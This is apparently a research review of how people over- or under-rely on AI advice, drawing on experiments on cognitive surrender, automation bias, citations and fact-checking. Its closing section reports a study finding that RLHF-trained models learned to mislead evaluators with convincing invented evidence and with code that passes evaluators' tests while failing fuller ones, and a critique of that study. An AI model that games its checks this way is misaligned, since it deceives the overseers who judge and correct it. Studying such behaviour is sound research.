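### Money at stake, and advice that appears unasked

Search engines and writing assistants often show AI text that nobody requested. Study 4 imitated this by automatically showing the AI's reply beside every question. When no money was at stake, declining to answer fell from 34.5% to 1.2%, almost the same fall as in Study 3, where people had to ask for the advice. The similarity isn't surprising, because participants in Study 3 asked for advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions. The effect evidently doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI. Study 4 didn't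 collect confidence ratings, so it is unknown whether unrequested advice raises confidence as much as requested advice does.

Before collecting the data for Studies 2 to 4, the researchers registered a prediction that money would make people decline more often and that having an AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three studies, as the effect of money never differed reliably between people with and without AI. In Study 2, money had no reliable effect on declining in either group. In Study 3, it raised declining by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. In Study 4, the increases were 5 points without AI, which could be chance, and 6 points with it.

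Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that money and AI acted largely independently, but this depends on measuring the effect of money in percentage points. In Study 3, money increased the rate of declining by less than a third among people without AI, from 31.7% to 40.7%, but more than quadrupled it among people with AI, from 1.7% to 7.8%. Neither measure supports the prediction. Even with money at stake, people with AI declined far less often than people with neither AI nor money at stake.

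Money had a clearer effect on accuracy, raising the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in each study when AI was available. It also led participants to ask for advice less often, on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2 and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid the advice, so they must have rejected it more often.

They still accepted too much of it. Under the payment rule, the answers in Study 3 add up to an average loss over six questions of 36 cents for people with AI and 3 cents for people without it, compared with no loss for someone who declined every question.

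### A lower threshold, or a stronger belief

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation, which fits the confidence ratings, is that participants may have kept their usual threshold and believed they had passed it. Under the payment rule, answering earned money on average if the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimates they should have answered most questions.

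If anything, the people without AI answered too readily. Their confidence averaged 37.7 when money was at stake, yet they declined only 21% of the questions and got more wrong than right.

Encouraging people to admit ignorance may do little for those who think the AI has just supplied the answer, because they need a reason to doubt it.

### "Cognitive surrender"

The film questions tested what people remembered, and most participants had little relevant knowledge. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used problems that people can solve with the information given. Their seven questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem suggests a quick but wrong answer. In the test's best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

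Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. This design avoids a weakness of the film studies because the same people received both good and bad advice without knowing which was which.

The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 238 could use the AI. They opened the chat on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Two further experiments added a time limit of 30 seconds per question, or a combination of payment and immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. The table shows the share of right answers:

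| Experiment and condition | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or payment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2: no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2: time limit | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3: payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the second experiment, the AI figures include only participants who opened the chat at least twice, which is partly why the gap between right and wrong advice looks wider there.

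Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts the AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning. They apply the label whenever someone opened the chat and followed a wrong answer. That would include anyone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, so the label implies more about people's thinking than the experiment measured.

The follow rate also overstates the AI's influence. Its wrong answer was the intuitive one, so some participants would have given it anyway, and the researchers did not collect answers before the chat to measure how many. In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points across all questions, but people opened the chat on only 53% of them. If the AI made no difference on the rest, a rough estimate is that it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where people used it, which is a large effect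 but much smaller than one would expect from the 80% follow rate.

People were also more confident when they had AI. At the end of the first experiment, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers at 65.3% on average without AI and 77.0% with it. Those who had received more wrong advice were not reliably less confident. The third experiment asked about confidence after every question. Confidence averaged 77.5% without AI and 82.2% with AI available, and it was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. People were still more often right when they were more confident.

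The time limit did not make participants follow the AI more often, although the researchers had expected it to. It lowered accuracy by a similar amount whether participants got correct advice, wrong advice or no advice. Participants who got correct advice under time pressure still did much better than those who worked alone with no time limit.

Payment and feedback made participants more selective. They followed right advice 92.2% of the time, compared with 87.6% without payment and feedback, and rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0%. But they were still 19 points less accurate with wrong advice than when working alone under the same conditions. Because the researchers always combined payment with feedback, the effect could come from either.

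### Was it reasonable to defer?

Whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person knew when making it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the AI's advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the published procedure mentions no warning about the AI and no feedback after an answer, and many participants had probably found that chatbots get most facts right. For someone who is only 30% confident in their own guess, taking the AI's answer is a reasonable choice.

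The AI's poor record was also specific to one model. On 9 July 2026 the researchers asked three stronger models the same six questions, giving each model one attempt per question. By the published scoring key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three. All three wrongly answered the question about which vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. With GPT-5.5, the same willingness to defer would have looked like good judgement, because a participant who copied its answers would have scored 83%, about three times the unaided score.

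Participants also saw little that could have warned them that the AI was guessing. When asked about the figurehead on a pirate ship, the AI said it was a boar in one recorded reply, a crocodile in another and a wolf in the third. Each participant saw at most one of these replies, so nobody could see that the answers differed.

Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and their results support this. Their AI was wrong about half the time, yet people who could use it in the first experiment got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for people who couldn't. If $a$ is the share of questions on which the AI is right, and people keep treating it the same way, their accuracy in per cent is

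$$71.0\,a + 31.5\,(1-a).$$

This exceeds the unaided 45.8% whenever $a$ is above 0.36, so any AI that got more than 36% of these questions right would have improved their results. Their increased confidence is harder to defend, because it rose by 12 points while their accuracy rose by only about five.

The effect of money is the best evidence that participants were not simply making a considered judgement about the AI. Ten cents doesn't change which of two answers is more likely to be right. Yet in Study 4, where everyone in the AI groups saw the same kind of advice, money raised the share of right answers from 7.2% to 14.3%. Evidently, some participants who weren't offered money could have done better but had not tried. Saving effort is reasonable when nothing is at stake, but only a belief that the AI is usually right on such questions could justify feeling 76% sure.

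Choosing questions the AI tended to get wrong made it easier to separate the effect of good information from the effect of having any answer at all. People should become more confident and decline to answer less often when an AI is reliable, but in these studies its answers were nearly worthless and people became confident anyway. The advice also displaced people's own knowledge. Because random assignment made the groups comparable, people with AI in Study 2 would have got about 28% right on their own, but they got 10%.

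The design can't show how often this happens in everyday use, where people choose their own questions, can ask again, and may open a source. The researchers did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere, or test whether the rate of declining falls as much when the AI is usually right. No group received the same wrong answers from a person or a website, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

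### When people give advice too little weight

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found nearly the opposite problem. Their 89 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, marked the direction they thought it was drifting, and stated how likely they were to be right. They then saw an adviser's estimate and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. An answer counted as right if it was within 10 degrees.

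Each participant worked with seven artificial advisers, for 54 rounds each. The researchers based the advisers on the participant's results. One matched the participant, two were 20 points more or less accurate, two were 20 points more or less confident, and the last two had confidence that tracked their accuracy either closely or not at all.

On average, the advisers were as accurate as the participants, so the best general policy was to settle about halfway between the two estimates, which corresponds to a weight of advice of 0.5. In the first of two experiments, participants gave advice a weight of only 0.36, but it still raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%. With the most accurate adviser, their accuracy rose by 16 points but remained 6 points below the adviser's and 12 points below that of an ideal statistical model with the same information.

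Ignorance about the advisers was not the main cause. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants how accurate and how confident they and each adviser were. Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.35, and their use of it was not reliably closer to the ideal. In both experiments, participants also gave too much weight to advisers who were confident on average, even when those advisers were no more accurate than others.

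The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) presents this as a finding about AI. The advisers were simple programs that drew a line and marked a confidence level, with no words or reasons, so the study is only indirect evidence about chatbots, but its result agrees with much earlier research on advice in general. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

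### How both results can be true

How confident people were before they received advice may explain much of the difference. Zonca and colleagues asked participants to commit to an estimate first, and in the first experiment participants were 69% confident on average, although only 46% were right. The more overconfident participants were, the worse they used advice. In the film study, people without AI were only 30% confident, and those with AI did not have to form an answer before consulting it. Someone who has no idea what colour the turtle was has no opinion to defend against the AI's answer, and can only accept it, guess or decline to answer.

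The kind of answer also matters. People can move their estimate of a direction partway towards another estimate, but they have to choose between a boar and a crocodile. Someone who thinks the AI is more likely than they are to be right about the figurehead should take its answer, which an experimenter would record as complete deference. A similar belief about the dots would justify only a partial shift. A weight of 0.36 and a follow rate of 80% are therefore not on the same scale.

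Feedback probably accounts for some of the rest. Zonca and colleagues' participants learned the truth after every round, and the least accurate adviser did not lower their accuracy. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice twice as often when they received both feedback and payment. People answering the film questions had no such chance to learn that the AI was unreliable. But feedback seems to protect people from bad advice better than it teaches them to make full use of good advice, since the people watching dots still gave advice too little weight after dozens of rounds.

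Both problems also appear in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Participants usually accepted whatever the AI told them when they opened the chat, but they didn't open it on nearly half the questions. On questions where the AI was set up to give the right answer, participants got 71% right. They would have gotten 100% if they had asked it every time and followed its reply.

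## How often do people catch a wrong answer, and do cited sources help?

People miss most of the wrong answers an AI gives them, and professional training only partly prevents this. Links to good sources help somewhat, but most people never open them, and those who do still miss many errors. Users also tend to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages don't support the text.

### Telling wrong answers from right ones

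Being good at catching errors means rejecting wrong answers more often than right ones. Signal detection theory separates this ability from general suspicion.

The theory assumes that every answer causes the reader some amount of doubt, and that the reader rejects an answer when the doubt passes a threshold. Wrong answers cause more doubt on average, but the two kinds overlap. In the standard version, doubt follows a bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong ones. The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is how far the reader's threshold lies from the midpoint between them. If $H$ is the share of wrong answers the reader rejects and $F$ is the share of right answers she rejects,

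$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. A $d'$ of zero means the reader can't tell right from wrong at all. A positive $c$ means she leans towards accepting.

The follow rates in the first cognitive surrender experiment, 92.7% for right answers and 79.8% for wrong ones, mean that people who opened the chat rejected 7.3% of the right answers and 20.2% of the wrong ones. This gives

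$$d' = -0.83+1.45 = 0.62, \qquad c = \tfrac12\,(0.83+1.45)=1.14.$$

These people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and leaned strongly towards accepting answers. If they had become more suspicious without getting better at telling them apart, so that $c$ fell to zero, they would have caught 62% of the wrong answers but also rejected 38% of the right ones.

A lean towards accepting is not a mistake in itself. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting cost the same, and the AI is right with probability $p$, the best criterion is

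$$c^{*}=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With a $d'$ of 0.62, a criterion of 1.14 is best for an AI that is correct about two thirds of the time. The AI in the experiment was correct about half the time, so the best criterion was zero. For an AI that is correct 90% of the time, the best criterion is 3.5, which means accepting almost every answer.

These figures are approximate because they pool many people and questions. Suppose two readers both have a $d'$ of 1, but one has a criterion of 0 and the other a criterion of 2. Their average rejection rates are 38% for wrong answers and 16% for right ones, which give a $d'$ of only 0.70. The participants in the experiment may therefore have been somewhat better at spotting errors than a $d'$ of 0.62 implies.

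Shaw and Nave ran two further experiments, and the same calculation gives:

| Experiment and condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or payment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| 2: no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 2: time limit | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
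| 3: payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

With 30 seconds per question, people showed no ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The negative value could be due to chance, and some people who appeared to reject an answer may have run out of time.

Payment and feedback roughly quadrupled $d'$ and changed the criterion much less, so greater suspicion alone can't explain the result. $d'$ probably rose partly because people worked harder on the problems, since they also solved more of them without AI. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can tell that an AI's answer of 10 cents is wrong without any clue in the answer itself.

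In the first experiment, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to. In the second experiment, trust still predicted how often people followed the AI, but the reasoning score did not.

### Doctors and other professionals

In a randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning when they received flawed suggestions from GPT-4o. The 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult the suggestions, which were free of errors for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% of the physicians consulted them. The physicians came from several medical institutions in Pakistan and took part between June and August 2025,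 according to the abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

Both groups had AI, so the difference between them combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. It can't show whether the second group would have done better with no AI. The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists long shifts among the conditions that make doctors accept advice uncritically, and written cases don't reproduce those conditions.

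A study of radiologists shows the effect of experience more clearly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for such images. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to make the product look credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

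| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, experience changed readers' accuracy by less than three percentage points. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. A department whose AI was rarely wrong would therefore have little chance to learn which staff could catch its errors.

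The table doesn't show how often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, because a radiologist could reject one and still choose another wrong category. The run of ten correct suggestions may also have made them more trusting than they would be with a new product.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a similar pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. They were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. The review says right advice raised their probability of a correct decision tenfold, but this probably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often than others do.

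People can catch some errors without special expertise. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six nonexistent cases invented by a language model. Lawyers know how to look up a case, so they must have failed to check or seen no reason to.

### Citations and trust

A citation lets readers check an answer, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust, using 303 participants in March 2024. Each person entered ten questions of their own, read ChatGPT's reply of up to three sentences to each, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, others saw one per answer, and others saw five. For some of the people shown citations, the links were taken from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

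People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations did not raise trust more than one did. They rated answers with random citations lower than answers with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues state that even random citations raised trust compared with no citations, but the only direct comparison they describe covers random citations that people had checked. In that comparison, the difference disappeared, with an average of 7.55 for answers with checked random citations and 7.73 for answers without citations.

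People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 58% of the people who saw citations never checked any. A check required only holding the mouse over a citation number to see a web address, not reading the page. People who checked trusted the answer less, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it.

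The experiment has two other weaknesses. The researchers treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the differences between groups are less certain than reported. Also, ChatGPT wrote each answer before the researchers' software searched Google for related pages, so even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answer. The study did not test whether they supported it.

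Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, looked at what users prefer in practice. Between March and May 2025, visitors to a public website typed in whatever they wanted to know, received answers from two unnamed AI search systems, and could vote for the better one. The researchers collected 12,652 votes and used them to estimate how the features of an answer related to its chance of winning. In simplified form, the model is

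$$\ln\frac{\Pr(A \text{ wins})}{\Pr(B \text{ wins})}=s_A-s_B+\beta\,(x_A-x_B),$$

where $s$ is the overall strength of each system, $x$ is a feature such as the number of citations, on a standard scale, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the feature goes with winning.

Answers with more citations tended to win ($\beta=0.209$), as did longer ones ($\beta=0.334$). For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. Winning was associated almost as strongly with the number of claims with irrelevant citations ($\beta=0.273$) as with the number of supported claims ($\beta=0.285$). Between two equally strong systems, a one-unit lead on either count corresponds to a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim made no reliable difference.

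Among the irrelevant citations, the researchers found pages only loosely related to the claim, invented connections, and inferences slightly beyond what the page stated. A reader would have to open the page and read it with some care to notice these problems.

These results are correlations, and they measure which answers users preferred, not whether users believed them. Longer answers contain more claims and so have room for more citations of every kind, and some users may have liked the extra detail. Still, the votes give developers little incentive to make sure that citations support the text. Miroyan and colleagues saw reasoning models discard irrelevant pages before answering, and these models cited fewer sources than comparable models. They still won often, although their citation counts alone would have predicted fewer wins.

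*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier evaluation by Liu and colleagues, in which popular AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate citations and unsupported statements, and a 2023 case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references. In the summer of 2024, Kim and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, 12 factual questions. They found that all its sources existed and were relevant, and that the sources tended to be accurate. This was a small and easy test, using short questions with known answers, so it doesn't establish how well citations support a long report.

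### When the sources are good

Kim and colleagues attached those sources to answers they had generated with ChatGPT, to test whether good sources help people catch errors. They chose two-option questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each of the 308 participants saw eight answers from a fictional AI called Theta, four right and four wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

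The first two columns of figures give the share of Theta's answers that people adopted. The others follow from them.

| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 52.6% |
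| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 51.5% |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the wrong answer sounds more plausible. Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. With sources alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but they were still right only 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

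The best format depends on how often the AI is right. Sources alone did slightly better here, where Theta was right half the time. If people kept responding the same way, adding an explanation would give better results once the AI was right more than 57% of the time, because more people would accept its right answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that offered them. In an earlier study, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT clicked links in 64% of cases, compared with 26% in the experiment. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher probably leads people to check more than they would alone.

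| | Accuracy, Theta right | Accuracy, Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources shown, none clicked | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Sources shown and clicked | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who clicked the links did better, especially when Theta was wrong. But they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the pages were real and relevant. They may have skimmed past the crucial sentence or opened only one of the three pages. More careful people may also have both clicked more and answered better, in which case the links explain less of the improvement.

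In this experiment, people who left the links unopened accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw no links, so unopened links did not seem to make people more gullible. Several participants wrote that an answer without links looked suspicious, and others wrote that links made an answer more credible. On average, links made people more confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 and lowered the share who would have asked a follow-up question from 65% to 47%.

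This may explain why Ding and colleagues found that citations raise trust, while Kim and colleagues found that they reduce over-reliance. A link can make people more confident in general and still sometimes lead them to a fact that changes their answer. That benefit depends on the quality of the sources, and irrelevant or invented ones would only reassure people.

### The cost of checking

Checking takes time, and most of that time goes on answers that turn out to be right. If a check takes $t$ minutes, a share $e$ of answers is wrong, and the check catches a share $q$ of those errors, then

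$$\text{minutes per error caught}=\frac{t}{e\,q}.$$

Suppose 9% of answers are wrong, as in Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews. If a reader spends one minute per answer checking the first source and catches half the errors, each error caught takes about 22 minutes. If opening four more sources takes another four minutes per answer and reveals another 30% of all the errors, each of those takes about 148 minutes. Sources that copy the first would take just as long to read and reveal no new errors. So each added source gives the reader more to check, and the reader usually catches fewer errors per extra minute.

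In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent 2.1 minutes on a question and were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked a source, compared with 1.1 minutes and 49.2% when they didn't. If the clicking caused the whole difference, each additional right answer took more than nine minutes of extra work. That isn't worth the time for a piece of trivia, but it would be well worth it for a dose of medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

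Readers seem unable to pick out the doubtful answers and check only those, which would save time. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants clicked on sources for 27% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. A well-written wrong answer gives readers little reason to suspect an error and check for it.

### Contradictions, and answering first

Contradictions in an explanation can reveal that an answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. One was Theta's explanation for the Brazil question, which put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

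The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and the three questions where they occurred may have been easier. About seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Kim and colleagues suggest having software find and highlight contradictions, which seems sensible given how many readers missed them. Training a model to write smoother explanations without making its answers more accurate would remove one of the few clues readers have that an answer is wrong.

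Another approach is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Someone who has already worked through a problem can compare their reasoning with the AI's and will notice if the two disagree. The experiment with moving dots suggests a drawback, since its participants always estimated first and then gave good advice too little weight. Answering first also does little to help someone who has no idea of the answer. It seems best suited to problems people can work out for themselves, such as the bat and the ball, or to professionals reading a scan.

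### An AI fact-checker that did not help

A reader without time to check an answer could ask a second AI to do it. An early test of this went badly. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a fact-check of each headline by ChatGPT 3.5, a now very old model, and others saw fact-checks written by people. One group of participants judged whether the headlines were accurate.

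| | ChatGPT: true | ChatGPT: unsure | ChatGPT: false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points, mostly by persuading people that true headlines were true. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT seemed to do well on false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, so it could do little to increase belief in true headlines, the main way the human fact-checks had helped.

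ChatGPT's answers also made some beliefs less accurate. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points. Two headlines are weak evidence, but ChatGPT's wording may explain the rise. When it was unsure, it often wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information on whether the event had happened. Some readers may have remembered only that the event was possible.

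Other participants could choose whether to see each of ChatGPT's fact-checks. About half opened nearly all of them, and the rest opened only a few. Participants opened them about as often for true headlines as for false ones. As with the links beside Theta's answers, whether people checked seems to have depended more on the person than on whether the claim was true.

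## How do visible failures become hidden ones?

An AI can answer more questions correctly than its predecessor and still leave its users with more errors they don't notice. This happens if it guesses where the older system declined to answer, or if its mistakes are harder to spot. A steady average score can also hide new errors on questions the model used to get right.

### Three systems compared

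If a system gets a share $w$ of questions wrong and users catch a share $q$ of those errors, the share of questions that end in a hidden failure is

$$h = w\,(1-q).$$

The table uses invented figures for three systems that each receive 100 questions. Visible failures are abstentions plus the errors that users catch.

| System | Right | Abstentions | Wrong | Errors caught | Visible failures | Hidden failures |
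|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 25 | 5 |
| B | 82 | 2 | 16 | 20% | 5.2 | 12.8 |
| C | 95 | 1 | 4 | 10% | 1.4 | 3.6 |

System B gets 12 more questions right than A but has more than twice as many hidden failures. It abstains on 18 fewer questions, so it also gives six more wrong answers. If users still caught half the errors, hidden failures would rise from 5 to 8. They rise to 12.8 because users catch a smaller share. Users catch the smallest share of all with System C, but it makes only four errors.

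Replacing system 1 with system 2 lowers hidden failures when

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} < \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_2}.$$

C makes 40% as many errors as A, below its limit of 56% (0.5/0.9). B makes 160% as many, above its limit of 63%. Any system with fewer than five errors per 100 questions would have fewer hidden failures than A, even if its users caught none of them.

### From "I don't know" to a plausible guess

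In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models from 2020 to 2023. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and rearranged information such as a conference schedule. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

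Larger models and models trained further to follow instructions gave more right answers. But the further training also replaced many avoidant responses with wrong ones, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Early models tended to avoid questions by producing text that nobody could read as an answer, rather than by admitting their limits. Readers could see that those responses had failed, but they may not notice a plausible wrong city or sum.

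The models made more errors on harder questions but seldom avoided answering correspondingly more often. In a separate study, people judging the models' outputs often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as hard. The models made few errors and people missed few of them only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check. For example, anyone can compare the letters of an anagram with those of the proposed word.

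Better performance can also expose people to errors by changing what they use a model for. The earliest models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody relied on them for arithmetic. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which gave people a reason to use them as calculators. But these models still sometimes failed on sums as simple as 3913 + 92.

*From Loops to Oops* (2024) found a similar pattern in the Pythia family of models. When writing biographies of obscure subjects, the larger models stated more facts and made up a larger share of them. On two sets of factual questions, larger models also invented more, even when the prompt showed them how to abstain.

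Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues describe how a model fails by dividing its wrong answers by all its responses that are not right. This ratio is 33% for System A, 89% for B and 80% for C. It makes B and C look almost equally bad, although B makes four times as many errors as C, so the ratio needs to appear beside accuracy.

The study left out models that use tools or reason at length. Its researchers later published dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a collection of examples can't show how common the failures are. Later test results show that developers can reverse the trade. On SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions described earlier, Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models:

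| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% |

The newer model made about two thirds fewer errors than o4-mini and was only two points less accurate, but a ranking by accuracy would still put o4-mini first.

Models from 2026 still differ widely. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, publishes almost the same ratio, called the "hallucination rate", for its AA-Omniscience benchmark. In a recent version of the results, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, so it abstained or gave a partial answer on nearly every question it did not get right. GPT-5.5 is closer to System B. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, it answers more questions correctly than its peers on this benchmark, but it also answers wrongly more often and abstains less often.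 A low rate alone proves little about usefulness, since the lowest rate in an earlier version of the results, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

### From obvious mistakes to convincing ones

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They build a reward model that predicts how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to write answers with high predicted ratings. If raters overlook certain errors, this training may favour those errors over ones that raters notice.

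Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. They had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

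| Task | Source of the reward | Accepted before RLHF | Accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, while accuracy barely changed. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

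Before the training, the story model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent, so readers had fewer of the contradictions that sometimes help them catch errors. The programs became harder to read but more likely to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. One program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

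However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The reward model never received the stories, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The training software also cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and without that information a model can improve its rating only by arguing better.

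Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups, supplying the full stories but also using a newer model and a different prompt. Training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, but they found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problem descriptions. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

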